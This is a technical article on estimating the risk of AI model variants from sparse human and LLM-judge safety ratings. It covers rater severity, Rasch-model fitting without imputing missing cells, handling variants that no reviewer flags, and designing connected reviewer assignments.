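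All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by correlation, as many do, would not have seen that two candidates could differ in severity by a fifth of the scale. Trained people differed much less. On English essays that two of them had marked, their averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the language models' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will spread out more than two people, but after allowing for that, Sunkavalli estimates that the judges' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

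The table below compares the three sets of severities. The last column converts each gap into an odds ratio, which is the most severe reviewer's odds of choosing the harsher of two neighbouring ratings divided by the least severe reviewer's odds.

| Study | Reviewers | Material | Gap in logits | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Niu and colleagues | 5 people | AI conversations | 2.49 | 12 |
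| Sachdeva and Boudol | 9 language models | Social media comments | 1.09 | 3 |
| Sunkavalli | 12 language models | Essays | 2.72 | 15 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the rating scales differ and a larger panel is more likely to include an extreme member.

Whether gaps like these matter depends on how much the rated material varies. In Sunkavalli's data, the judges' severities had a standard deviation of 64 points, compared with 117 for essays on the same topic. If two equally good essays went to two different judges picked at random, the difference in marks due to severity alone would have a standard deviation of about 90 points. If the same judges marked both essays, that difference would cancel. This is why the complete designs in these studies, in which every reviewer rates every item, are good for measuring severity. It is also why they understate the trouble severity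 causes when reviewers rate different items.

Updates to the judges made the problem worse. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and severity shifted in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave marks that were 133 points lower on average than those from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rewording the marking instructions left the judges' order of severity largely unchanged in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. An automated judge's severity therefore depends on its version and prompt, so an estimate from last month's audit may be out of date.

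Correcting for a judge's severity removes only part of its error. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average offset from 100 human-marked essays and subtracted it, which reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error was disagreement about individual essays. On some essay sets the offset also varied with essay quality, so no single correction could remove it.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* offers similar evidence. Eight people and 17 small open-weight language models rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities, and every model rated every summary. The paper adjusted for severity within each panel by fitting one many-facet Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the language models' ratings. It mainly studies which summaries remain hard to judge after that adjustment, rather than how much severity varies. The two panels' adjusted estimates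 of quality correlated at only 0.37, or 0.69 when limited to the three human experts and the seven larger language models. Even these smaller panels disagreed about which summaries were better, which no severity correction can fix.

### Is severity an error or a judgement?

Some researchers object to correcting for severity. A strict reviewer may have a reasonable view of harm, and subtracting their severity treats that view as a defect. Aroyo and colleagues built DICES on the premise that what counts as safe depends on social and cultural context. Niu and colleagues accept that their 2.49-logit spread may be legitimate disagreement, which retraining the raters would remove.

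The best evidence for the objection comes from psychiatry. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists each rate the same 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The researchers calculated agreement statistics but did not fit a latent-trait model. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. Expert A, the highest rater, averaged 0.55 points more overall than Expert C, the lowest.

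The gap between experts was 1.69 points on the scale for how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. In an interview, C explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A sensible clinician could hold either standard, but an average of the two experts' scores reflects neither.

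This is a real difference of opinion, but "severity" describes it poorly. A reviewer who gives nearly everything a 2 provides little information about which responses are worse. It is also unclear whether C was strict in general. C gave the highest scores of the three on the two scales for potential harm, but the paper first describes 5 as the best score on every scale and later says that higher harm scores indicate more harm. If 5 is best, C was the strictest expert on boundaries but the most lenient on harm, and no single severity value could describe both.

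The main reply to the objection is that using raw averages doesn't respect reviewers' views either. If only a lenient reviewer rates variant A and only a strict one rates variant C, the strict reviewer's standard affects only C's average, because that reviewer never saw A. Where shared ratings allow it, adjusting for severity holds both variants to the same standard.

An analyst who adjusts for severity can still report the disagreement, because the output includes the reviewers' severities, which can be used to estimate what different reviewers would probably say. For a variant with θ = −2, the average reviewer would call 12% of responses unsafe. A reviewer 1.25 logits stricter than average would call 32% unsafe, and one 1.25 logits more lenient would call 4% unsafe. These two reviewers are about as far apart as the extremes in the DICES sample. Publishing all three percentages gives readers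 more information about the disagreement than a raw average does. It also preserves more than a majority vote, which discards the minority's verdict on each response.

Still, the objectors are right that if one reviewer notices a real harm that everyone else misses, the model will record that reviewer as severe, because adjustment uses the average reviewer as its reference point. They are also right that this reference point, which may not matter much for ranking variants, matters a great deal for deciding whether any of them is safe enough to release, because that decision needs a standard and the average reviewer is only one candidate.

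Adjustment also assumes that a reviewer is stricter by the same amount on everything. That assumption fails for the DICES raters, whose differences vary by topic, and for the language models, whose differences vary by target group. Subtracting one number per reviewer then leaves part of the disagreement in the variants' scores, where it looks like a difference in risk. Raw averages would not fix this. The analyst needs extra terms for reviewer and topic, or separate results for each kind of harm.

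Ratings can sometimes reveal why a reviewer is strict. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, went back to DICES-350 and inferred each rater's working rules from their verdicts. They used a language model to mark which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject, and then searched for combinations that predicted an unsafe verdict. They compared individual raters' rules with ones learned from experts' verdicts, and the rules of demographic groups with each other. This turned up several reasons for strictness:

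- Some raters flagged a conversation because the user was offensive, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply.
- Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions did not clearly allow or forbid.
- Millennial raters as a group objected when the chatbot responded kindly to someone who believed the Earth was flat and then moved on. Older raters were more likely to accept this.

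Oesterling and colleagues distinguish between operational failures, ambiguous policies and differences in values. Any of these can make a rater look severe, and a Rasch model could give all three the same severity value. But operational failures call for better training, ambiguous policies for clearer instructions, and differences in values for a decision about whose standard should apply.

These explanations are not sharply distinct. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. The findings about offensive users and changes of subject rely on expert verdicts, which the psychiatrists' ratings give some reason to distrust. Oesterling and colleagues also warn that people often cannot say accurately how they reached a decision, which is a reason for caution about interviews like those with the three psychiatrists. C's long run of 2s does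 fit C's explanation, though.

The objection is much weaker for automated judges. Correcting a 133-point shift between two versions of Claude Sonnet, or the change in MiniMax M2.5 when it received its questions separately, does not seem to suppress anyone's view of harm. But if someone has deliberately instructed a judge to apply a strict policy, its severity is that person's choice, and the same arguments apply as for a human reviewer.

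More data would help establish whether a reviewer is consistent, follows the instructions and is equally strict on every topic, but not which standard of harm is correct. Whoever commissions the ratings has to choose one, ideally before seeing the results, because afterwards they will know which variants do better under each standard.

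## How is risk estimated without filling in missing ratings?

To estimate risk, an analyst looks for the risk and severity values that make the existing ratings most probable. An empty cell has no rating whose probability could change, so it doesn't affect the search.

### The likelihood of the existing ratings

Let y be a single rating, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and let P be the model's probability of an unsafe verdict in that cell. The rating that occurred had probability P if it was unsafe and 1 − P if it was safe. Multiplying these probabilities over all the ratings gives the likelihood. Its logarithm is a sum, which is easier to work with:

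ℓ = Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)], over rated cells only

Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, use this form for tests in which each person answers only some of the questions. Their motivating example is an education dataset with 393,656 people and 10,000 questions, where only 2.6% of the cells have an answer. Uto and Ito (2025), in *Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation*, instead sum over every cell and multiply each term by 1 if a score exists and by 0 if it does not. The two versions give the same result, whatever placeholder is in the empty cells.

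The best values are those at which the slope of ℓ is zero. Under the binary model, logit P = θ + s + e, the slope of one rating's term with respect to θ is simply y − P. Adding these differences over all of a variant's ratings and setting the sum to zero gives the variant's estimating equation:

number of unsafe verdicts = Σ P, over the variant's rated cells

The left side is the total that reviewers observed, and the right side is the total the model expects. Each reviewer and each prompt has an equation of the same kind. Empty cells appear on neither side of any equation. If a variant has 50 ratings, the expected total must equal the observed total over those 50, and nobody has to guess what other reviewers would have found.

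A computer can solve the equations by trial and correction. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes a method that starts every parameter at zero. The computer raises a variant's θ slightly if the variant has more unsafe verdicts than the model predicts, and lowers it if the variant has fewer. It adjusts the other parameters in the same way until the predicted totals match the observed ones. The log-likelihood of a Rasch model has no false peaks where this search could get stuck, and Peng and colleagues show that if a solution exists, it is unique once the zero point of the scale is fixed.

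### Solving the three-variant example

In the earlier example, the lenient reviewer 1 flagged 30 of 100 responses from variant A and 10 of 100 from B. The strict reviewer 2 flagged 40 of 100 from B and 50 of 100 from C. All four cells use the same prompts, so the prompt term can be left out. With P(A,1) as the probability that reviewer 1 flags a response from A, the equations are:

| | Observed total | Expected total |
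| --- | --- | --- |
| Variant A | 30 | 100 × P(A,1) |
| Variant B | 50 | 100 × P(B,1) + 100 × P(B,2) |
| Variant C | 50 | 100 × P(C,2) |
| Reviewer 1 | 40 | 100 × P(A,1) + 100 × P(B,1) |
| Reviewer 2 | 90 | 100 × P(B,2) + 100 × P(C,2) |

The row for A gives P(A,1) = 30%. That accounts for 30 of reviewer 1's 40 unsafe verdicts, so P(B,1) must be 10%. Similarly, the row for C gives P(C,2) = 50%, which leaves 40% for P(B,2). These values for B automatically satisfy its row.

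The next step separates risk from severity. Reviewer 1's odds of flagging a response from B are 1/9 and reviewer 2's are 2/3, six times as high. B's risk is the same for both reviewers, so the difference in their severities is ln 6, or 1.79 logits. The severities must sum to zero, which gives s₁ = −0.90 and s₂ = +0.90. Subtracting a reviewer's severity from the logit of the rate that reviewer observed gives θ:

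| Variant | Logit of observed rate, minus severity | θ | Rate for a reviewer of average severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.85 − (−0.90) | 0.05 | 51% |
| B | −2.20 − (−0.90) | −1.30 | 21% |
| C | 0 − 0.90 | −0.90 | 29% |

A is the riskiest variant, followed by C and then B. On the raw averages, C was the riskiest by 20 points. The reversal depends on how much stricter reviewer 2 is than reviewer 1, and only the ratings of B show the difference. A ranks above C as long as reviewer 2's odds are more than 2.3 times reviewer 1's.

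The solution also implies rates for the two empty cells. Reviewer 2 would flag 72% of A's responses, and reviewer 1 would flag 14% of C's. An analyst can calculate these predictions after the fit, but the fit does not use them. Recommendation systems make similar predictions, such as which films a customer will like. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, notes that filling in missing entries is the main purpose of such systems, whereas psychometricians mainly want the parameters.

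The example has four filled cells and four free parameters, so the model fits perfectly whether or not its assumptions are true. If reviewer 2 is strict about B but not about other variants, the 72% and the ranking are both wrong, and there is no way to tell from these data.

### Four ways to fit the model

The calculation above is joint maximum likelihood, which treats every parameter as a fixed unknown. Three other methods are common, and all four leave out the empty cells.

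| Method | What it assumes | How it uses the rated cells | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | Nothing about how the parameters are distributed | Matches observed and expected totals | Bias when some parameters have few ratings; infinite estimates |
| Conditional | A Rasch model, in which totals hold all the information about the parameters it removes | Compares ratings within each total | Cannot fit a 2PL model; learns nothing from unanimous verdicts |
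| Marginal | One set of parameters follows a distribution, usually normal | Averages their likelihood over that distribution | Bias if the distribution is wrong |
| Bayesian | A prior distribution for every parameter | Combines their likelihood with the priors | Depends on the priors when ratings are few |

The joint method is biased because it estimates too many parameters from too little data each. In an exam with a fixed number of questions, every new candidate adds another ability to estimate, so the errors in the question difficulties do not average out as candidates are added. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study of Estimation Methods for the Rasch Model* (Robitzsch, 2021) gives a standard correction, which multiplies the difficulties by (I − 1)/I, where I is the number of questions. This shrinks them by 20% for a test of five questions and by 1% for a test of 100. Truong and Koyejo therefore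 consider the joint method good enough for AI benchmarks with more than 100 questions.

In red-team data the problem is reversed, and the prompts are the parameters with too little data. Suppose again that ten reviewers rate twenty variants on 400 prompts and fill a tenth of the matrix. Each variant then has 400 ratings, but each prompt has only 20. The Rasch model treats rows and columns alike, so the same correction can serve as a rough guide. The joint method would exaggerate the differences between variants by about 5% with 20 ratings per prompt, and by about a third with four.

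Some statisticians think the method's poor reputation is undeserved. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) rejects the stereotype that the method is inconsistent, meaning that its estimates miss the true values even with unlimited data. *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023), which treats randomly assigned exam questions as a case of missing data, cites simulations in which the method was among the most efficient.

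Conditional maximum likelihood avoids the bias by removing the troublesome parameters altogether. Suppose one reviewer rates a response from variant A and a response from variant B to the same prompt, and flags exactly one of them. The probability that the flagged response came from A is:

exp(θ_A) / [exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)]

The prompt's strength and the reviewer's severity both cancel. With the estimates from the example, the probability is 79%. Exam statisticians usually condition on each candidate's total, which removes the abilities. A red-team analyst could instead condition on each prompt's total, which would remove the 400 prompt terms and leave the risks and severities. But a prompt on which all the verdicts agree contributes nothing to the estimates, and with well-defended variants that may be most of the prompts.

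In a related approach, *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) randomly pairs each person's answers to different questions and treats each pair as a contest between the two questions. This also removes the person's ability from the estimation.

Marginal maximum likelihood keeps the numerous parameters but treats them as draws from a common distribution. If the variants' risks follow a distribution p(θ), each variant contributes:

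L = ∫ P(its existing ratings | θ) p(θ) dθ

Twenty variants are too few to choose p(θ) reliably, especially if ten are checkpoints from one training run and another is a fine-tune with its safeguards removed. A normal curve describes such a group badly, and Robitzsch notes that a wrong distribution can bias the other parameters. It may be safer to assume a distribution for the 400 prompts and estimate each variant's risk separately. Psychometricians also disagree about how to analyse tests in which a candidate's early answers determine the later questions. *Item parameter estimation in multistage designs* (Steinfeld and Robitzsch, 2021) reports that some prefer the conditional method for these tests because it needs no assumption about the distribution of ability.

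Bayesian fitting uses a prior distribution for every parameter and produces a range of plausible values for each θ, called its posterior distribution. This usually requires drawing thousands of samples. A version that takes less computation finds only the peak of the posterior. With normal priors, this is equivalent to joint maximum likelihood with a penalty on extreme values.

None of these methods corrects for gaps that depend on the missing rating itself.

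### Variants that nobody flags

The estimating equations have no finite solution for a variant that reviewers never call unsafe. Its observed total is zero, but its expected total is a sum of positive probabilities. Lowering θ brings the expected total closer to zero without ever reaching it, so the estimate diverges to minus infinity. The estimate for a variant that reviewers always call unsafe diverges to plus infinity. Reviewers and prompts whose verdicts are all the same also have no finite estimates.

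This is a serious problem for safety ratings because a variant with strong defenses may well have no unsafe verdicts. Some programs leave such variants out, which would remove the safest ones from the ranking.

Robitzsch describes several ways to get a finite estimate. One is to move the observed total slightly away from the extreme. *TopicResponse* (2016), which fits a Rasch model to data from online courses, adjusts the total by one response, so zero becomes one. Another is to add a normal prior for θ. A third is Warm's estimator, which is equivalent to using Jeffreys' prior. When every rating has the same probability of being unsafe, Warm's estimator works like adding half an unsafe verdict and half a safe one.

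These choices matter. Suppose reviewer 1 also rates a variant D and flags none of its 100 responses. If reviewer 1's severity stays at −0.90, the estimates are:

| Adjustment | θ for D | Rate for a reviewer of average severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal prior, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | −2.7 | 6.4% |
| Count one unsafe verdict instead of none | −3.7 | 2.4% |
| Normal prior, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | −3.8 | 2.3% |
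| Warm's estimator | −4.4 | 1.2% |

D is the safest of the four variants in every row, but its estimated rate of unsafe responses varies by a factor of five. The data are the same each time, so the whole difference comes from the adjustment. For a variant like D, an upper limit is more informative than a single estimate. If reviewer 1's true rate for D were 3% or more, the chance of 100 safe verdicts in a row would be less than 5%. A 3% limit for reviewer 1 puts θ below about −2.6, and the average reviewer's rate below about 7%, before allowing for uncertainty in reviewer 1's severity.

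The prior's mean matters as much as its width. Truong and Koyejo give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 as the usual prior for ability, which makes sense when 0 represents an average AI model. But in the example, θ = 0 means that the average reviewer flags half of a variant's responses. If D had only ten ratings, all of them safe, its estimated θ under this prior would be about −1.15. D would then rank as riskier than B, even though no reviewer had flagged it. Estimating the prior's mean from all the variants avoids this pessimistic starting point.

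In marginal maximum likelihood, the assumed distribution also keeps estimates finite. *On multidimensional item response theory* (2007) explains that the usual choices of population density are enough to do this. This applies only to parameters with an assumed distribution, so if the prompts have one but the variants don't, a variant's estimated θ can still be infinite.

### What filling the gaps would do

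In the three-variant example, different ways of filling the two empty cells produce very different results. The table gives each variant's average rate of unsafe verdicts after filling:

| Treatment of the two gaps | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as safe | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Fill with the variant's own average | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| Fill with the reviewer's average | 37.5% | 25% | 35% |
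| Fill with the fitted model's predictions | 51% | 25% | 32% |

Counting gaps as safe makes A look like the safest variant, although the model estimates that it is the riskiest. This rule also rewards developers for limiting access, because every cell that outsiders cannot rate lowers the average.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the treatment of gaps can affect a ranking. The index ranks 135 countries on AI governance, normally filling gaps with the average of similar countries. As a check, the researchers also ranked the countries with the gaps left unfilled. Most countries' ranks changed little, but Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine moved by ten places or more. These two were among the countries with the most missing data, lacking five and eight, respectively, of the 15 indicators from outside sources.

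Filling in missing ratings with the variant's own average reproduces the misleading raw averages. Using the reviewer's average does better because it partly accounts for the reviewer's severity, and here it gets the order right. But it assumes that A and C are typical of the variants each reviewer saw, which reduces the gap between them from 19 points to 2.5.

Dropping every variant with a gap would leave only B. In a large sparse matrix, it would often leave nothing.

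Filling each empty cell with the statistical model's own prediction, as in the last row of the table, adds no information. Each prediction adds the same amount to the observed and expected totals, so the estimating equations still balance and every θ stays the same. But the program now counts 600 ratings instead of 400, so it reports standard errors that are too small. Multiple imputation reduces this problem by creating several filled-in tables with different plausible values and combining the results. If it uses the same model and ratings, though, it is a roundabout way to get what the observed-cell likelihood gives directly.

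Imputation with a different model can make the estimates worse. Uto and Ito deleted some entries from complete sets of expert scores, then tested two common methods of filling the gaps. K-nearest neighbours fills a gap using data from people with similar scores, while a random forest learns to predict each score from the rest. Both gave less accurate estimates of ability than leaving the gaps empty.

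### When imputation adds information

Imputation can improve on leaving cells empty if it draws on evidence that the existing ratings lack. Uto and Ito's method does this by having an automated grader read the unscored answers. They tried it on short answers by 511 Japanese students, essays by 327 students, and the responses of 33 language models to 100 writing tasks. They graded the students' work with a small language model trained on the answers that experts had scored, and the language models' responses with GPT-4o, which was given the scoring rules but no training examples.

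At every level of missing data, ability estimates based on the predicted scores were more accurate than estimates with the gaps left empty. The difference was statistically significant in every case except the language models with 10% of scores missing. On the student data, the method was more accurate with 80% of scores missing than the other approaches were with 62% missing.

One student's results show why using the text of the answers helps. The student's true scores on three questions were 4, 5 and 3, but the third was missing. All three scores gave an ability estimate of 0.35, while the two high scores alone gave 1.77. The nearest-neighbour method filled in a 5 based on those high scores, which raised the estimate to 2.35. The automated grader used the text of the weak third answer to predict a 2, which gave an estimate of 0.09.

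This is good evidence for using an automated judge when human ratings are scarce, but weaker evidence for filling a human reviewer's empty cells with the judge's scores, because a judge that reads a transcript produces a new rating with its own severity. Uto and Ito's model has no severity term, and they treat the predicted scores as certain, which they acknowledge could make the ability estimates overconfident. They suggest treating AI graders as distinct raters in a many-facet Rasch model. In a rating matrix, the judge would have its own column and rate enough of the same transcripts as the human reviewers to compare its severity with theirs.

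In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) combine human and automated ratings of AI outputs without filling in missing ratings. They first fit a statistical model to plentiful automated ratings, which gives each AI model and each prompt a position on several latent dimensions. They then hold those positions fixed and use a small number of human ratings to learn how people's judgements relate to them. Each judge has separate parameters. With as little as 10% of the human ratings, the method recovered rankings of AI models within categories of prompts. It also predicted average scores for AI models that no person had rated.

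The data concerned general quality and preferences, so the results may not carry over to safety. The confidence intervals ignore error from the first step, which is reasonable only if automated ratings are abundant. Because the method is designed to predict human ratings, its latent dimensions have no fixed meaning and do not provide a risk scale.

Both methods require the variant's response to the prompt. An automated judge can rate a response that nobody has rated. But if nobody has run the variant on that prompt, or the developer has not given access to it, there is no response to rate, and any value in the cell would again be a guess based on the other ratings.

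### Is leaving a gap empty a hidden form of imputation?

Adeleke and colleagues argue that imputation is unavoidable. They point out that if an index skips a missing indicator, the result is the same as filling it with the average of the country's other indicators in that group. They think an average from similar countries is usually a better guess.

Skipping a missing rating has the same effect on an average as filling it in with the average of the other ratings. Variant A's average is 30% whether the analyst skips reviewer 2 or assumes that reviewer 2 would also have flagged 30% of its responses. Skipping reviewer 2, who is strict, therefore treats them as if they were as lenient as reviewer 1.

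The argument does not apply to the observed-cell likelihood, which includes no value for reviewer 2's rating of A. Filling that cell with 72% would leave the estimates unchanged, but the 72% is a result of the fit, calculated from A's risk and reviewer 2's severity, so the analyst does not have to supply it. Because the fit does not use the 72% as evidence, it does not make the estimates look more precise. The analyst does have to assume that the model holds in the cells nobody rated, for instance that reviewer 2 would be as strict with A as with B and C. This assumption about how reviewers behave may be false, but it does not add a made-up rating to the data.

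A prior comes closer to inventing data. *TopicResponse* compares its adjustment for extreme totals to a weak prior, and Warm's estimator can have the same effect as adding one imaginary response, half safe and half unsafe. These additions are assumptions about the variant's overall risk and do not fill in any particular reviewer's missing rating. They also affect the estimate less as real ratings accumulate. Suppose a reviewer of average severity flags 80% of a variant's responses, and θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimated rate is 71% with ten responses and 79% with 100.

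In this case the prior makes the less-tested variant look safer, although reviewers found the same rate of unsafe responses in both variants. An analyst can check for such effects by refitting the model with a wider prior and seeing whether the ranking changes. If a variant has no ratings, its estimate is the mean of the prior. The results should list that variant as unrated, because a θ in the middle of the scale would look like a finding of average risk.

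## How must reviewers' assignments overlap?

A latent-trait model can compare two variants only if shared ratings link them. In the three-variant example, variant B was the link because both reviewers rated it. Without some link, the model cannot separate a reviewer's severity from a variant's risk, however many ratings there are.

### Ratings as a graph

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points with lines between some of them. To turn ratings into a graph, draw a point for every variant and every reviewer, and a line wherever a reviewer has rated a variant. The example becomes a single path:

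A – reviewer 1 – B – reviewer 2 – C

The design is connected because the lines lead from any point to any other.

Suppose reviewer 2 had never rated B. The graph would then have two parts, one with A, B and reviewer 1, and the other with C and reviewer 2. Reviewer 1 rated both A and B, so A is still 1.35 logits riskier than B. But C's risk could be anything. Raising reviewer 2's severity and lowering C's θ by the same amount leaves every predicted rate unchanged, as these three solutions show:

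| How much stricter reviewer 2 is | Predicted rates for A, B and C | A's θ minus C's θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 logits | 30%, 10%, 50% | −0.85 |
| 0.85 logits | 30%, 10%, 50% | 0 |
| 1.79 logits | 30%, 10%, 50% | +0.94 |

All three fit the ratings perfectly, and would still do so with 10,000 ratings per cell. Making the severities sum to zero doesn't help, because that constraint fixes only one zero point and there are now two to fix.

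Software may still print a ranking when the design is split. Facets is a widely used program for many-facet Rasch models, and Winsteps' manual page *Subset connectedness* warns that for a split design it reports one of infinitely many equally good solutions. Facets labels the separate parts, but in a Bayesian fit the priors supply the missing comparison between them, and the output can look normal.

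### Finding the parts

You can check a small design by hand. Start by labelling any variant 1, then give the same label to every reviewer who rated it, every variant those reviewers rated, and so on until there is nothing new to label. If any variants or reviewers are still unlabelled, you can repeat the process from one of them with a new label. Variants with different labels are not comparable.

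Checking that the graph of variants and reviewers is connected is not enough if the model also has prompt terms. Suppose both reviewers rate every variant, but half the variants are tested only on plain requests and the other half only on jailbreaks. The graph is connected, but we cannot tell from the ratings whether the second half is riskier or the jailbreaks are just stronger. Winsteps gives the same example with two exam tasks and two groups of candidates. A more general check uses a table with one row per rating and a 1 in the columns for its variant, reviewer and prompt. In a connected design, the rank of this table (its number of independent columns) is the number of columns minus two.

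Having many marks doesn't guarantee that examiners can be compared, because the design can be split without anyone noticing. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analysed nine sittings of PACES, a clinical exam for doctors in the UK. Two examiners watch each encounter and mark it separately, and each candidate meets ten examiners. Together, the nine sittings had 1,259 examiners and 142,030 marks, and the design was connected. But sittings 8 and 9 alone split into 19 unconnected parts, because examiners at one centre often had no colleague in common with examiners at another. Sittings 1 and 9 were connected, as were all three sets of three sittings that the researchers tried.

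If two reviewers both rate B but neither flags any of its responses, B links them in the graph, but their ratings of it don't show which reviewer is stricter. The formal condition for a useful link comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates competitors' strengths from the results of their contests. The binary model without prompt terms has the same form if each rating is treated as a contest between a variant and a reviewer, which the variant wins when the verdict is unsafe. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, cite the classic result that finite, unique estimates exist only if a chain of wins leads from every competitor to every other. A variant so safe that it is never rated unsafe has no wins, so no chain can pass through it to connect two reviewers.

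### The price of an indirect link

In the original example A and C are connected, but only through four cells of the rating matrix, and each cell adds sampling error. If a cell has n ratings and a share p of them are unsafe, the variance of its logit (the square of its standard error) is about 1/(np(1 − p)). The difference between A and C comes from adding and subtracting the four logits, so the variances add up:

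| Cell | Share unsafe | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, reviewer 1 | 30% | 0.048 |
| B, reviewer 1 | 10% | 0.111 |
| B, reviewer 2 | 40% | 0.042 |
| C, reviewer 2 | 50% | 0.040 |
| Total | | 0.240 |

The standard error is 0.49, the square root of the total. A's estimated lead over C is 0.94 logits, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 1.91. A is probably riskier than C, but the interval includes zero, so the difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level. If reviewer 2 had rated both A and C, at the 72% and 50% that the statistical model predicts, those two cells alone would have given a standard error of about 0.30.

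Almost half the variance comes from reviewer 1's ratings of B, because a cell with few unsafe verdicts gives an imprecise estimate of its logit. A linking variant with θ = 0, which reviewer 1 would flag 29% of the time and reviewer 2 71%, would have reduced the standard error to 0.43. Even unlimited ratings of A and C would leave a standard error of 0.39 from the two cells for B.

Variances combine like electrical resistances. Each cell has a resistance equal to its variance, resistances add along a single path, and a second path lowers the total. Han and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally. Their bound on the error in a comparison depends on the effective resistance between the two competitors, plus a term for how well connected the whole graph is. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) shows that when each pair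 has many comparisons, the relative error grows with the square root of the graph's resistance. It also proves a nearly matching lower limit on the error, so a better estimation method cannot make up for a badly connected design.

Printed standard errors can omit this added uncertainty. According to Winsteps, splitting a design has no effect on the standard errors in Facets. If the severities are treated as known, A's standard error is 0.22 and C's is 0.20, which gives 0.30 for the difference between them. That figure would be the same if the link through B had 100 ratings, ten or none. The analyst needs a standard error for the difference that includes the uncertainty in the severities.

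### Comparing assignment designs

The resistor rule makes it easy to compare designs before rating starts. Suppose ten reviewers will give 2,000 ratings in total across ten variants, and each rating has about an even chance of being unsafe. The last two columns give the standard error of the difference between two variants, for the best-linked and worst-linked pairs.

| Design | What each reviewer rates | Best pair | Worst pair |
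| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full crossing | All ten variants, 20 responses each | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Common linking set | One variant alone and one extra variant that everyone rates, 100 responses each | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ring | Two variants, each shared with a different neighbour, 100 responses each | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Open chain | The same, except that the last reviewer spends all 200 ratings on one variant | 0.28 | 0.85 |

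Full crossing performs best, although it uses no more ratings than the other designs. In an exam it takes a lot of work, because every rater has to mark every performance. A model variant can produce as many responses as needed, so each reviewer can rate a different small batch from every variant. The extra work is in giving ten reviewers access to ten variants. The batches also need comparable prompts, or else the design must link the prompt terms too.

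The open chain is connected, but it compares the variants at its two ends through nine reviewers. Closing it into a ring roughly halves the worst standard error. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used a ring of 99 raters, each judging four pieces of music, two shared with the previous rater and two with the next. If all the links were equally precise, the standard error for comparing raters on opposite sides of that ring would be about five times as large as for neighbours.

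Studies of human raters are mostly consistent with this arithmetic. *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* found the least bias with full crossing, while nested designs, where separate groups of raters mark separate groups of examinees, gave biased estimates. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared ways of distributing a fixed number of ratings. When most examinees had only one rating, standard errors were smallest if all raters scored the same linking set, but giving every examinee two raters was better still.

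More surprisingly, they found that with two raters per examinee, standard errors were slightly higher when each rater shared one examinee with each of many partners than when each shared many examinees with only two partners. The resistor rule suggests the opposite for raters far apart on a ring. The differences were small, especially for the examinees' abilities, so rotating the pairs widely seems neither very harmful nor essential.

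McEwen (2015), in *Development of a Software Prototype*, generated incomplete designs for eight raters and 24 objects and found that connectivity varied greatly even among designs with the same number of raters per object. Counting raters and ratings is therefore not enough to judge a design, and McEwen recommends drawing the graph before collecting any ratings. Random assignment tends to leave gaps in the graph when the sampling rate falls below a certain level.

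A connected design can use very few ratings. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* starts from a complete set of 1,152 ratings, in which 12 judges each marked three essays by each of 32 examinees. It then constructs a plan with 96 ratings, in which only one judge reads each essay. Each examinee's three essays go to three different judges, so the examinees link the judges. With a twelfth of the data, the standard errors would be at least about three and a half times as large. The plan also assumes that each examinee is equally able on all three essays once the model has allowed for the essays' difficulty.

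### How large must the linking set be?

Researchers disagree about how many performances raters need to share (the "linking set"). *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018) reports simulations in which a smaller linking set hardly affected the estimates for examinees and tasks, and affected those for raters somewhat more. Estimates based on three, six or eight linking performances had correlations of 0.99 or more.

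The examiner-video study, *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* (Yeates, McCray and colleagues, 2022), is less reassuring. It used an exam in which 113 medical students performed 12 clinical tasks before eight separate groups of examiners. To link the groups, 76% of the examiners also scored four videos each. The researchers then deleted some of the video scores and recalculated each student's adjustment (the adjusted score minus the raw score). The median correlation with the four-video adjustments was 0.93 for three videos, 0.85 for two and 0.52 for one. With one video, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.91 depending on which video they kept.

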